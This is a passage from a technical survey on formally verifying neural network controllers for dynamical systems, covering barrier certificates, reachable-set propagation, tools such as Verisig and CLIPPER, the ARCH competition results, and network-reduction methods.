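*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark that is a simple example. Of its two variables, x₁ stays constant and x₂ grows at a rate equal to its own value. Runs start with x₂ between 2.7 and 3.3, and x₂ is at most 2.3 in every unsafe state. The function B(x) = 2.5 − x₂ proves safety because it is at most −0.2 at the start, it is at least 0.2 in the unsafe states, and its rate of change is −2.5 wherever it equals zero.

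The strict inequality matters. Suppose that dx/dt = 1 and B(x) = x³. At x = 0, B has a rate of change of 3x² = 0, so it would pass a test that required only a rate of at most zero, yet the state moves from negative to positive values. The strict test is sound but incomplete. A parked car never reaches the wall in front of it, but because its state doesn't change, every B has a rate of change of zero and fails the test.

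This condition also assumes that the controller reacts continuously. If the controller holds each action until its next reading, the safety proof needs the discrete-time condition or a separate argument about the time between readings.

### Learning the barrier function

Finding B by hand is difficult for most systems, so researchers often train a second network to represent it. The training program samples states and penalises the network wherever one of the three conditions fails. A penalty of zero does not prove that the network satisfies the conditions everywhere, because they may still fail between the samples. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* that methods which skip verification and rely on more data cannot give rigorous guarantees.

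The usual remedy is a loop between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains a candidate, and the verifier either proves all three conditions or returns a state where one fails. The learner adds that state to its data and retrains. Mandal and colleagues also add nearby points, so that training corrects the network across the whole neighbourhood instead of making it memorise one state. The loop is not guaranteed to finish, but if it does, the proof is valid however the candidate was found.

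In discrete time, a verifier that supports the plant's operations can treat the controller, one step of the plant and B as a single large network. The continuous-time condition is harder to verify because it multiplies the gradient of B by the plant's equations. The gradient of a network is itself a product of matrices, one per layer, that change with the state.

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, extend the standard layer-by-layer bounds to such products. If p is at least p₀ and q is at least q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, and therefore

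pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀.

The right-hand side is linear in p and q. The method applies this bound, a McCormick relaxation, first to the products inside the gradient and then to the product of the gradient and the dynamics. It approximates the plant's equations by linear functions plus a bound on the error. This gives a linear lower bound on the whole condition in each small region. If the bound is too weak to decide a region, the method splits the region along its longest edge and tries again.

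They compared the new method with dReal, a solver for nonlinear arithmetic, on systems with two to four state variables. On two barrier networks with two layers of 64 neurons, dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds, while the new method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds. dReal timed out on two others, including one with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, which the new method verified in 145 seconds. The new method's longest run took 36 minutes, although the network had only two layers of 64 neurons. That run examined about three million regions, compared with 9,142 for the larger network.

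These functions are control barrier functions, which have a different third condition. Vertovec and colleagues make B positive on the safe side and require that, in every state with B(x) ≥ 0, some permitted action achieves

dB/dt ≥ −B.

Under such actions B shrinks at most exponentially, so if B starts above zero, it never reaches zero. The proof shows that a safe action exists, but not that any particular controller chooses it. A verified function of this kind is therefore a control envelope, and a learned controller still has to pass a separate check or run behind a filter. None of the six test systems includes a learned controller, and four have no control input.

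### Training until the loss is a proof

Kranzlmüller and colleagues remove the separate verifier from the loop. Their training program does not sample single states. It passes entire sets of states through the barrier network and computes bounds that hold for every state in each set. The loss adds three penalties:

- max(0, ε − lower bound of B on the unsafe states)
- max(0, upper bound of B on the starting states)
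- max(0, ε + upper bound of dB/dt), summed over regions that together contain all states with B(x) = 0.

ε is a small positive number that enforces the strict inequalities. If the loss reaches zero, all three conditions hold everywhere in the region, so no separate proof is needed. The set of states with B(x) = 0 changes whenever the network does, so the program finds it again in each round by dividing the state space into pieces and discarding those where the bounds on B exclude zero.

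The method found a valid barrier function for all 13 benchmark systems from each of ten random starting networks, with average times per system ranging from 0.5 to 19 seconds. On a linear system with eight variables, it took 1.0 second, while FOSSIL, a tool with a learner-verifier loop, took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in eight of ten attempts. FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 systems, including one where it took 0.1 seconds and the method took 19.

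The systems have up to nine variables, but the barrier networks are tiny. In eight of the 13 cases, including every system with more than three variables, the network is a single linear layer, so the boundary between safe and unsafe is flat. The other five networks have hidden layers of five to ten neurons. Kranzlmüller and colleagues also chose the settings separately for each system. When they tested alternatives on one of the harder systems, a single linear layer failed every time and the best alternative succeeded in nine of ten attempts. As in the work on control barrier functions, no system has a neural controller. Adding one would require bounding its outputs on every region too.

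Whether safety is guaranteed for all time also depends on the region where the conditions hold. In four of the benchmarks, the first variable grows at a rate of about 1, and the region is 0.6 wide in that direction. Every run therefore leaves the region within about 0.6 time units, and the proof covers it only until then. A guarantee for all time requires an invariant set that runs cannot leave through the edge of the region.

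### Docking a spacecraft

Mandal and colleagues tested learned certificates on a system steered by a neural controller. In their test, a small spacecraft, whose state consists of two position coordinates and two velocities, has to dock with another. Its speed must stay below 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for every metre between the two spacecraft. They first trained controllers of seven sizes without verification and simulated each 4,000 times. All except the smallest docked in at least 99% of the runs, but a controller with two layers of 32 neurons stayed within the speed limit in only 5%.

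Their certificate proves both safety and arrival. It combines a barrier function with a Lyapunov function, which falls along every run until the system reaches its goal. Writing V for the combined function, they require

- V(x) ≤ β for every starting state
- V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state, with α > β
- if V(x) ≤ β and x is not a goal state, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

If V starts at or below β, it stays there until the craft docks, so the craft meets no unsafe state on the way. V has a lowest value, so it cannot keep falling by ε forever, and the craft must eventually dock. However, the proof gives no useful limit on how long docking takes. Mandal and colleagues use ε = 10⁻⁷, so V could take ten million steps to fall by 1.

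The controller had two layers of 20 neurons and the certificate two layers of 30. The learner trained both together, so the verified controller differs from the initial one. The verifier was Marabou, with a limit of 12 hours per attempt. In 25 attempts on five starting areas, the basic method produced one verified certificate, for the smallest area.

A change called filtering worked better. It fixes V at −10 in the goal states and at 1.2 in the unsafe states, so the network only has to learn its values in the other states. The second condition then holds automatically, but the verifier must check that no step from a state with V(x) ≤ β lands in an unsafe one. With filtering, all five attempts succeeded for starting positions up to 2 metres from the target in each direction. Two of five succeeded at up to 3 metres, and none succeeded beyond that.

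Composing certificates extended the verified area further. The set of states that one certificate covers becomes the goal of the next controller, which starts from a larger area. A simple switch selects the outermost controller needed and changes to the next one when the craft reaches the current controller's goal set. Because each stage provably reaches the set where the next guarantee applies, the craft provably docks. With five stages, the verified area reached 11 metres in each direction, whereas the original task starts the craft up to 150 metres away. Across five attempts at the last stage, the total time for all stages ranged from 5.7 to 9.1 hours, counting only the fastest attempt at each earlier stage.

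### Looking back several steps

Some true properties fail the one-step test because a single state says too little about what led to it. k-induction assumes that the property has held for k steps in a row:

- no run reaches an unsafe state in its first k states
- if k consecutive states are safe, the next state is safe too.

With k = 1, this is ordinary induction. The crosswind proof used k = 2 because a single position on the road does not show how fast the car is drifting. A larger k can prove more properties, but the verifier has to handle k copies of the controller in one query.

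In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) applied a k-step check to the docking task to prove that the craft eventually moves towards the target. The check requires that, for some k, either |x| + |y|, a simple measure of distance, or the corresponding measure of speed has dropped by more than ε after k steps. If the craft never moved closer, its speed would have to keep dropping until it was negative, which is impossible.

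The original controller, with two layers of 256 neurons, failed this check in many regions for every k the researchers tried. In one case, a craft starting almost at rest just outside the docking area flew steadily away before turning around. The researchers reduced the layers to 20 neurons and changed the training reward to use the same distance measure as the proof. The verifier then proved the property for positions up to 25 metres away in each direction and speeds up to 0.2 m/s along each axis. The proof needed 71 subregions and values of k from 1 to 12. Half of the subregions took less than two seconds each, and the slowest took 72 minutes.

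The result is much weaker than the composed certificates. It does not cover the speed limit, and it does not show that the craft docks, because a craft that has moved closer might drift away again. The argument also requires the property to hold at every state along the run, but the check does not rule out a craft leaving the verified region before it turns towards the target.

### Computing the largest invariant set

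A learned barrier function gives one invariant set, but there may be a larger one that covers more starting states. In *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026) approximate the largest set of states within which some choice of actions can keep the system forever. Their neural network is part of the plant model, where it corrects the errors of simpler equations, and they do not specify a controller.

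Take the one-variable system again, without the disturbance and with actions u limited to 0.15 in size:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u.

From x = 1, the strongest correction gives 1.05, which is already unsafe. Only states with |x| ≤ 1.15/1.2, or about 0.958, can stay within [−1, 1] for one step. To stay safe for two steps, a state must be able to reach this smaller interval in one step, which lowers the limit to about 0.924. Repeating this calculation moves the limit towards 0.75, where 1.2 × 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.75. The largest controlled invariant set is therefore [−0.75, 0.75].

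For more complicated systems, Ye and colleagues divide the state space into boxes. They keep a box if one action provably sends every state in it back into the remaining boxes. They can't test infinitely many actions, so they bound the next state by linear functions of the action. These bounds divide the actions into finitely many groups. All actions in a group give the same test result, so testing one from each group is enough.

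The method produces an inner set and an outer set. The inner set is invariant under suitable actions and can serve as a control envelope. The outer set contains the largest invariant set, so the method proves that states outside it are dangerous, which a failed barrier candidate cannot do. In the one-variable system, a run that starts at 0.8 reaches at least 0.81 after one step and about 1.01 after nine under any controller.

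## Safety over a fixed time: propagating sets and unrolling the loop

Inductive invariants can be hard to find, and some requirements cover only a few seconds. For a fixed horizon, a verifier can follow the set of possible states forward from the start, one control step at a time. This needs no invariant, but the computed sets tend to become less precise as the number of steps grows.

### Following a set of states forward

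Set propagation starts from a set R̃(0) that contains every starting state. At control step k, the verifier

1. encloses the network's outputs, by computing a set of actions that contains π(x) for every x in R̃(k)
2. encloses the plant's motion, by computing a set R̃(k+1) that contains every state the plant can reach by the next reading, from any state in R̃(k) and under any of those actions
3. checks whether R̃(k+1) overlaps the unsafe set U.

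If the plant moves continuously, the second and third parts also have to cover the states between readings. Each R̃(k) over-approximates the real reachable set R(k), so the system is safe for N steps if no R̃(k) up to step N overlaps U. An overlap may be spurious, because R̃(k) can include states the system never reaches.

The one-variable system used above for invariants shows how a proof gets lost. Leave out its disturbance and suppose that the network happens to compute π(x) = −0.7x exactly:

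x⁺ = 1.2x + π(x) = 0.5x.

The loop starts between −0.5 and 0.5 as before, and every step halves the state. Suppose the verifier stores only a range for the state and a range for the action. In the first step the action lies between −0.35 and 0.35, so the verifier's upper bound on the next state is 0.6 + 0.35 = 0.95. In the second step the bound grows to 1.805, beyond the safe limit of 1. These bounds are loose because the two ranges don't record which action belongs to which state. Reaching 0.95 would require the action 0.35 at the state 0.5, but the network outputs −0.35 there.

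Linear bounds keep most of this information. Suppose that the verifier knows only that π(x) is within 0.05 of −0.7x. Substituting this into the equation before computing any range gives

0.5x − 0.05 ≤ x⁺ ≤ 0.5x + 0.05.

The largest possible size of the state then develops as follows:

| Step | Real system | Separate ranges | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.3 |
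| 2 | 0.125 | 1.805 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 3.43 | 0.15 |

Boxes also lose the connections between state variables, and the overestimate this causes is called the wrapping effect. For example, if a plant with two state variables rotates its state by 45 degrees around the origin at every step, a square starting set returns to its original position after eight steps. But the verifier replaces each rotated square with the smallest upright box around it, which is √2 times as wide, and rotates that box in the next step. After eight steps, its box is 16 times as wide as the real set.

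Most tools therefore use more flexible shapes. A zonotope consists of a centre plus bounded multiples of several fixed directions, and rotating one gives another zonotope with no loss of precision. A Taylor model describes the state as a polynomial in the starting values, plus a small interval that contains the error. As Sasaki and colleagues describe, the competition tool CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, a curved variant, for both the network and the plant. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant. The fourth tool, immrax, builds a larger system in which a single trajectory gives bounds on all trajectories of the original system.

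### Verisig: the network as a differential equation

Tools that enclose the motion of hybrid systems existed before anyone used them on neural controllers. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, made such tools applicable by turning the network itself into a hybrid system. Their networks use the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1:

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with σ′ = σ(1 − σ).

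The slope of the sigmoid depends only on its value. For a neuron with input z, let g(t) = σ(tz). By the chain rule,

dg/dt = z·g·(1 − g), with g(0) = 0.5 and g(1) = σ(z).

Solving this equation over one unit of artificial time therefore gives the neuron's output. For z = 2, g starts at 0.5, rises at an initial rate of 0.5 and reaches 0.88, which is σ(2).

The hybrid system has one mode for each layer. On entering a mode, it computes every neuron's weighted sum from the values of the previous layer, sets every g to 0.5 and restarts the clock. All neurons in the layer then evolve together until the clock reaches 1. A last jump computes the network's output, and the system then switches to the plant's dynamics. The same construction works for tanh, whose slope is 1 − tanh², but not for ReLUs.

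Ivanov and colleagues prove that the outputs this system can reach are exactly the outputs of the network, so the translation is an exact reduction. The method over-approximates only afterwards, when the tool Flow\* encloses the solutions of the differential equations with Taylor models.

Their first test was Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the other. The controller had two layers of 16 neurons, and the property was that the car reaches the top with a reward of at least 90 from any starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. They split this range into 13 intervals and proved the property for 12 of them, in 8 to 24 minutes each. The proof failed for the interval from −0.6 to −0.59, and a simulation from −0.6 then earned a reward of only 88, which showed that the property is false there. In a second test, they proved that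 a quadrotor stays within 0.32 metres of its planned path for 30 steps. The proof took about seven and a half hours over 16 pieces of the starting set, because the controller chooses among eight fixed actions and Flow\* had to follow every possible sequence of choices.

Verisig competed in an earlier ARCH competition, but none of the four tools in 2026 translates the network into differential equations as Verisig does. All four bound the network directly, layer by layer, which works for ReLUs as well as sigmoids. CROWN-Reach still uses Flow\*, but only for the plant.

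### CLIPPER: the plant as part of a network

*Closing the Loop* takes the opposite route. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, makes the plant part of one large network and analyses that with the methods of network verifiers. One control step has the form

x(k+1) = x(k) + δ·(F(x(k)) + H·π(x(k)) + ε(k)),

where δ is the length of the step, F gives the plant's own rates of change, H describes how the action enters, and ε is a bounded disturbance. For a horizon of T steps, CLIPPER chains T copies of this step into a single graph, which contains the controller T times. The inputs of the graph are the starting state and the disturbances. "No state along the way is unsafe" is now an open-loop query about the graph, and for a plant that really moves in such steps the unrolling is exact.

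The remaining obstacle is F. Network verifiers have linear bounds for a fixed list of basic operations, whereas a plant may contain terms such as speed times the cosine of the heading. They can bound such a term piece by piece, but CLIPPER encloses it as a whole. Its method is easiest to see for the upper bound of x² between 0 and 2. First, it takes values on a grid, here 0, 1 and 4 at the points 0, 1 and 2. The straight lines that join these values lie on or above x². Next, it picks a slope, say 2, and finds the lowest line with that slope that is on or above all three values, which is 2x. Between neighbouring grid points both the joining line and 2x are straight, so 2x stays on top there too:

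x² ≤ joining lines ≤ 2x.

This argument works for any slope, so the program can adjust the slopes to make the bounds as tight as possible. Splitting the range at x = 1 tightens them further. The upper bound is then x on the left half and 3x − 2 on the right half, which lowers the bound at x = 1 from 2 to 1. Lower bounds work the same way.

With F enclosed, CLIPPER can compute linear bounds on every later state in terms of the starting state and the disturbances. These bounds keep the dependencies between steps that boxes lose. Because computing them takes a lot of computation, CLIPPER first propagates boxes one step at a time and uses the linear bounds only where a check fails. If the bounds are still too loose, it can split the starting set or separate the two cases of a ReLU, as ordinary verifiers do. It can also split on a state in the middle of the run, for example on whether a vehicle's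 speed after 15 steps is above or below some value. In each case, the plant's enclosure at that step then has to cover only the speeds on one side of that value.

CLIPPER's method is sound because every real run satisfies the conditions of at least one branch, and each branch's enclosures contain every run that belongs to it. If CLIPPER proves the property for all branches, the property therefore holds for all runs. This proof covers only the plant discretized with Euler steps.

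In the experiments, CLIPPER never split a ReLU, because most of the looseness came from the plant. One controller, for a simple vehicle called the unicycle, has 500 ReLUs, but only seven could be either active or inactive on the first pass. On two benchmarks with 96 branches each, splitting in the middle of the run made the final set 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set, but took 15 to 25% more time.

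### CLIPPER's results on the competition benchmarks

The test set consisted of 12 instances from the 2025 ARCH competition, converted to Euler steps. In this form, four of the properties are false. CLIPPER proved six of the eight true ones. The table gives times in seconds, and a dash means that the tool ran without finding a proof:

| True property | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly |
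|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – | 12.0 |
| TORA (cart with a rotating weight), stay in bounds | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | – | 562 |
| Unicycle | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – | 3,941 |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 | unsupported |
| Navigation, standard controller | 865 | 265 | – | – | unsupported |
| Navigation, robust controller | 106 | 7.4 | – | – | unsupported |
| Quadrotor | – | – | – | – | unsupported |
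| Spacecraft docking | – | – | – | – | unsupported |

*Closing the Loop* reports a score of 10 of 12, which includes the four false properties. CLIPPER computed reachable sets for those four properties, but no proof was possible because they are false.

CLIPPER improves most clearly on OvertPoly, an earlier tool that encloses the plant in a similar way but passes the unrolled loop to an integer-programming solver. CLIPPER was between 24 and about 800 times faster on the three true properties that OvertPoly could handle, and it isn't limited to ReLU controllers. Its lead over CORA is narrower. CLIPPER proved one more property, but CORA was faster on three of the five that both proved. Those three involve vehicles that turn. CLIPPER represents sets as boxes, which can't turn with the vehicle as CORA's zonotopes can, so it has to split the problem into more pieces to counteract the wrapping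 effect.

The comparison also uses some of the other tools in a setting they were not designed for. CROWN-Reach has no mode for Euler steps, so the CLIPPER team changed its source code. In the competition, CROWN-Reach proved the cruise-control property in three seconds, and both it and CORA proved the quadrotor property that no tool could prove in this comparison. As with the single pendulum, whether some properties hold also depends on the version of the plant. Two TORA properties that fail with Euler steps are true for the continuous plant, and all four competition tools proved them.

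### The 2026 ARCH competition

In the competition, Sasaki and colleagues compared CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach on 12 benchmarks. Cruise control is one of the easiest. Each tool computed one enclosure of the gap between the cars and another of the required distance over the whole five seconds. The two enclosures never overlap, which proves the property.

A rough calculation shows that the benchmark property would hold even for a controller that never reacts to the lead car, so a proof of it is no evidence that the network brakes in time. The lead car loses about 9 m/s in five seconds. If the following car held its highest starting speed, 30.2 m/s, the gap would shrink in the worst case from 79 to about 67 metres over that time, still well above the required 52. The car would first break the rule between the sixth and seventh second.

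Other benchmarks separated the tools more clearly. Times are again in seconds, and a blank means that the report lists no result:

| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | | 7.1 |
| Attitude control | 5.2 | 3.2 | unclear | 7.2 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | no answer | 67 | | 825 |
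| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | | no answer |
| Navigation, standard controller | 412 | 135 | | no proof |
| Navigation, robust controller | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 227, from a smaller starting set | no answer | | |
| Spacecraft docking | no answer | | | no answer |

For attitude control, the competition report lists immrax's result as a violation in a table but describes it as a proof in the text. Three tools showed that a 12-variable airplane model violates its safety property, each by finding a run that leaves the permitted range.

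The two navigation controllers are the same size and have the same task, driving to a goal around an obstacle. The robust one was trained on sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the standard one. For the standard controller, CORA had to split the starting set repeatedly, and CROWN-Reach split it into 640 boxes.

In the aircraft benchmark, VerticalCAS, one of nine networks issues an advisory every second, and the pilot may respond with any of several accelerations. The property covers all of these responses. For tools that cannot follow them all, the organisers allow a simpler version in which the pilot either always chooses the middle acceleration or always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. A violation under either rule also violates the original property, but a proof covers only pilots who follow that rule.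 For an aircraft that starts with a descent of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety under the middle-acceleration rule but found a near collision under the other, so the original property is false in this case even though the middle-acceleration version holds.

The docking benchmark is still unsolved for the full starting set. Sasaki and colleagues attribute its difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. The starting set also leaves very little room below that limit. In its worst corner, the craft is 99 metres away and moves at 0.396 m/s, while the limit there is 0.403 m/s, so an over-approximation that adds 2% to the speed in the first moments overlaps the unsafe set. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of starting velocities, which leaves a margin of about 0.2 m/s.

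The pole-balancing benchmark is hard for a different reason. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and the property covers the period from 8 to 10 seconds, so a tool has to propagate its sets through 500 control steps. At the end, the pole's angle has to be within 0.001 of upright. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the many interactions between network and plant make the sets too large.

The 2026 competition reused the benchmarks and hardware of 2025, and the verdicts barely changed. The main progress was in speed. JuliaReach ran two to four times faster on several instances after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries.

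### Meeting in the middle

One way to avoid some of the accumulated error is to replace the last few forward steps with backward ones. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, propagate sets forward for F steps from the starting states and backward for B steps from the unsafe states. The backward calculation over-approximates the set of states from which the system may become unsafe within B steps. The system is safe for F + B steps if

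- none of the forward sets overlaps U, and
- the forward set at step F does not overlap the backward set.

If a run did become unsafe after step F, its state at step F would belong to both sets.

To prove that the system reaches a goal, the backward set must instead be an under-approximation, containing only states that are certain to reach the goal, and the forward set at step F must lie entirely inside it. FABRIC finds such backward sets by using samples to guess a box and then running a forward analysis to confirm that every state in the box ends in the goal.

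For the unicycle, FABRIC used backward steps for only the last three of the 50 steps in the horizon. With the largest of three controllers, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds, while FABRIC took 409 seconds to prove that the vehicle avoids the unsafe states and 385 to prove that it reaches the goal. A single forward run checks both properties, so it should be compared with FABRIC's total of 794 seconds, which is nearly four times as fast. On TORA, which forward analysis finishes in two to three seconds, the backward steps made the total time several times longer. For attitude control, they roughly doubled it.

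### Cutting a long task into segments

FABRIC still has to cover the full horizon. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) avoids this for tasks made of repeating parts. Its example is the F1/10, a small autonomous race car, on tracks built from five types of segment: straights, 90-degree left and right turns, and sharper left and right turns. The car must not touch a wall, and it doesn't know the track layout in advance.

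Every segment type has a pre-region, which contains the states in which the car may enter, and a post-region, which contains the states in which it may leave. The proof needs two conditions:

- From every state in a segment's pre-region, the car reaches the post-region without touching a wall, and does not leave the segment in any other state first.
- From every state in a post-region, the car enters the pre-region of the next segment, whichever type that is.

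If the car starts in a pre-region, the first condition guarantees that it reaches the end of the segment safely, and the second guarantees that it then enters the next pre-region, so the same argument applies again. The car therefore completes each segment and stays safe on any track made of these segments, however long. The reduction replaces one proof over an unlimited horizon with five short proofs, which Verisig supplied, and a check of the transitions. The composed docking certificates described above rely on the same principle, since each stage ends in a state where the next stage's guarantee applies.

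For example, if the car is allowed to enter a segment up to 20 centimetres from the centre line but a turn can leave it 25 centimetres off, the second condition fails, even if the car touches no wall. Widening the pre-regions to 25 centimetres fixes this only if every segment is safe for a car entering anywhere in the wider region and brings it back within 25 centimetres of the line. The regions are in effect an inductive invariant that the verifier checks once per segment instead of once per control step.

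A program proposes the regions. It simulates the trained controllers, records which entry states lead to a crash and where the others leave the segment, and computes the smallest boxes that agree with these records. Poorly chosen boxes cannot produce a false proof, because the verifier still has to prove the first condition for every state in them. The researchers changed the training rewards and repeated the procedure three or four times before a controller passed.

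The car has a separate network for each segment type, and another network predicts from the sensor data which one to use. This prediction can be wrong because the car's LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams, has a range of only 5 metres, so a sharp turn can look like a straight until the corner comes within range. The first condition therefore has to hold for the complete controller, including the steps in which it uses the wrong network. The sensor model uses 21 beams instead of the 1,081 in a full scan, because the difficulty of verification grows exponentially with the number of beams.

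### Stopping when the sets no longer grow

Set propagation can also end in a proof for all time without any segments. After each step, the verifier checks whether the newest set adds anything to the earlier ones:

R̃(k+1) ⊆ R̃(0) ∪ R̃(1) ∪ … ∪ R̃(k).

If it does not, call the union on the right I. A single step takes any state in R̃(j) to a state in R̃(j+1), so a step from I leads into one of the sets R̃(1), …, R̃(k+1), all of which lie inside I. I is therefore an inductive invariant. If it contains no unsafe state, the system is safe forever, even though the verifier propagated only k + 1 steps. For a continuous plant, the sets between the readings must also avoid U.

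With the linear bounds from the one-variable example, the test succeeds after one step. That step maps the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 into the interval from −0.3 to 0.3, which lies inside the starting interval.

The same test can run forever from a smaller starting set. If the state starts within 0.05 of zero, the bounds grow to 0.075, 0.0875, 0.094 and so on, approaching 0.1 without reaching it, so every new set is slightly larger than the last. The verifier can fix this by enlarging the starting set. States within 0.2 of zero move to within 0.15, and the test succeeds. This is sound because the larger set contains the original one. But if the verifier enlarges the set too much, it may include unsafe states, and the proof will fail.

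The test also needs variables that can settle. In the cruise-control benchmark, the state includes the positions of both cars, which keep increasing, so the sets always move on to new states. Replacing the two positions with the gap between them fixes this, but the lead car's speed still doesn't settle. The car never stops braking, and after about 16 seconds its speed in the model falls below zero and continues to drop. A proof for all time would need a model in which the braking ends.

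## Replacing the controller, the state space or the camera with a simpler model

Set propagation has to bound the controller's outputs at every control step, so each step takes a lot of computation when the network is large. It does not work for a controller that reads camera images, because no formula describes the images the camera might produce. In both cases a verifier can analyse a simpler model instead. The proof holds for the real system if it also accounts for a bound on the error between the model and what it replaces.

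### The substitution rule

Let π be the real controller and π̂ the stand-in. Suppose that a verifier has proved

|π(x) − π̂(x)| ≤ ε for all x in a region Z.

The loop to analyse is then

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π̂(x(k)) + e(k)), with |e(k)| ≤ ε,

where the disturbance e(k) may take any value within its limits at every step. If every run of this loop from X₀ avoids the unsafe states and stays in Z, the real loop is safe.

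This holds because, for any run of the real loop, we can choose e(k) = π(x(k)) − π̂(x(k)). Then π̂(x(k)) + e(k) is the real action, so the disturbed loop moves to the same next state. As long as the run is in Z, e(k) is within its limits, so the proof covers this move and the next state is also in Z. The same argument then applies to each later step.

The invariance proof for the one-variable system was an example of this rule. There the verifier had shown that |π(x) + 0.7x| ≤ 0.2, so the stand-in was −0.7x and ε was 0.2. Without the external disturbance, the loop to analyse is

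x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.7x + e = 0.5x + e.

Each step halves the state and adds at most ε, so the state settles within 2ε = 0.4 of zero. If the stand-in loop removed only a tenth of the state at each step, the limit would be 10ε. A small error in the action can therefore cause a much larger error in the state.

With ε above 0.5, the disturbance e could push the state from 1 out of the interval [−1, 1], so the proof for that interval would fail. The reduction is sound but not complete, because the real loop might still be safe when the proof fails. The difference between π and π̂ is a fixed function of the state and may always push towards zero, whereas e can push outwards at every step.

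### Smaller networks

The most direct replacement for a large network is a smaller one. Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, combine the two into a single network that feeds the same input to both and subtracts their outputs. A network verifier then bounds this difference, which gives ε. If the small network has fewer layers, they add layers that pass its values on unchanged.

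They tested this on a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons, which they replaced with two layers of five. The two networks' commanded accelerations differed by at most 1.0234 m/s². Computing the reachable sets for three seconds of driving, or 300 control steps, took 1.099 seconds with the small network and 12.355 seconds with the original. The verifier has to bound the large network only once, in advance, to find ε.

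An error of 1 m/s² is large compared with the lead car's braking command of 2 m/s². The proof still holds with this error because the cars start about 30 metres further apart than the rule requires.

The printed algorithm also contains a mistake. It widens the small network's outputs by ε/2 in each direction, but Xiang and Shao define ε as the largest distance between the two networks' outputs, so it should widen them by the full ε. This makes the printed reduction unsound. For example, if the original network always outputs 1 and the small one always outputs 0, then ε is 1, but the widened range is −0.5 to 0.5, which excludes the real output. A rough calculation suggests that the correction would not change the verdict for this car. Over three seconds, the missing ε/2 could move the following car about 1.7 metres further and increase the required distance by about 1.8 metres.

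*Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) shrinks the network during verification. Many neurons' outputs hardly vary over a given set of inputs, such as a sigmoid that stays near 1 or a ReLU that stays at 0. The method finds groups of neurons whose outputs all stay close to a common value, deletes them, and adds the range of their possible contributions to the next layer.

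Suppose two neurons each output between 0.98 and 1, and the next neuron weights them by 2 and −1. Together they contribute at least 2 × 0.98 − 1 = 0.96 and at most 2 × 1 − 0.98 = 1.02. The method removes both neurons and adds the range from 0.96 to 1.02 to the next neuron's constant. Their actual contribution always lies in this range, so a proof for the reduced network holds for the original.

The program tries a very small network first. If the bounds are too loose for a proof, it keeps more neurons and tries again, and in the worst case it ends with the original network.

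On classifiers of handwritten digits with two to six layers of 256 neurons, only 5 to 15% of the neurons remained, and the method still verified every test image. About 10% remained in a group of convolutional networks for colour photographs. On a property of the ACAS Xu networks, 61% remained, and the time fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds. The image networks probably shrank more because each query covers only tiny changes to one picture, which barely change most neurons' outputs. An earlier method had cut these networks to ten neurons, but Ladner and Althoff point out that its output bounds reached 10¹⁷, far too wide to prove anything.

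A reduced network is valid only for the input set it was built for and subsets of that set, but in a closed loop the input set changes over time. In the quadrotor benchmark, the aircraft has nearly settled at its target height after four seconds. Ladner and Althoff enlarged the reachable set at that point by a factor of 1.5 and reduced the network for the larger set. The verifier used this reduced network for 60% of the remaining control steps and the original network for the rest.

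### Networks that imitate a proven controller

Later work also applies the substitution rule in the opposite direction. At every step, a model predictive controller works out the best sequence of actions over a short horizon and carries out only the first. Engineers can prove such controllers safe, but the optimisation may be too slow for an on-board computer, so they train a network to imitate the controller. The controller with the safety proof is then π̂, and the network is π.

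*Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) gives the corresponding theorem. If the predictive controller tolerates errors of up to ε in its actions, and the network's actions are always within ε of the controller's, then the system controlled by the network always stays in the set of states that the predictive controller can handle. The paper designs the training to achieve a chosen ε, so the error does not have to be verified separately afterward.

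*ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) derives a network size that suffices for a given error ε. In its example, ε is 8.91 × 10⁻⁴, and the theorem guarantees that the loop converges to a set around the target. In 60 simulated runs from near the edge of the invariant set, the state entered the set around the target within nine steps and then continued to the target. The theorem doesn't guarantee convergence to the target because it allows for an error at every state, including the target. The proof for the one-variable loop has the same limitation, since it only shows that the state gets within 2ε of zero.

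### Dividing the state space into cells

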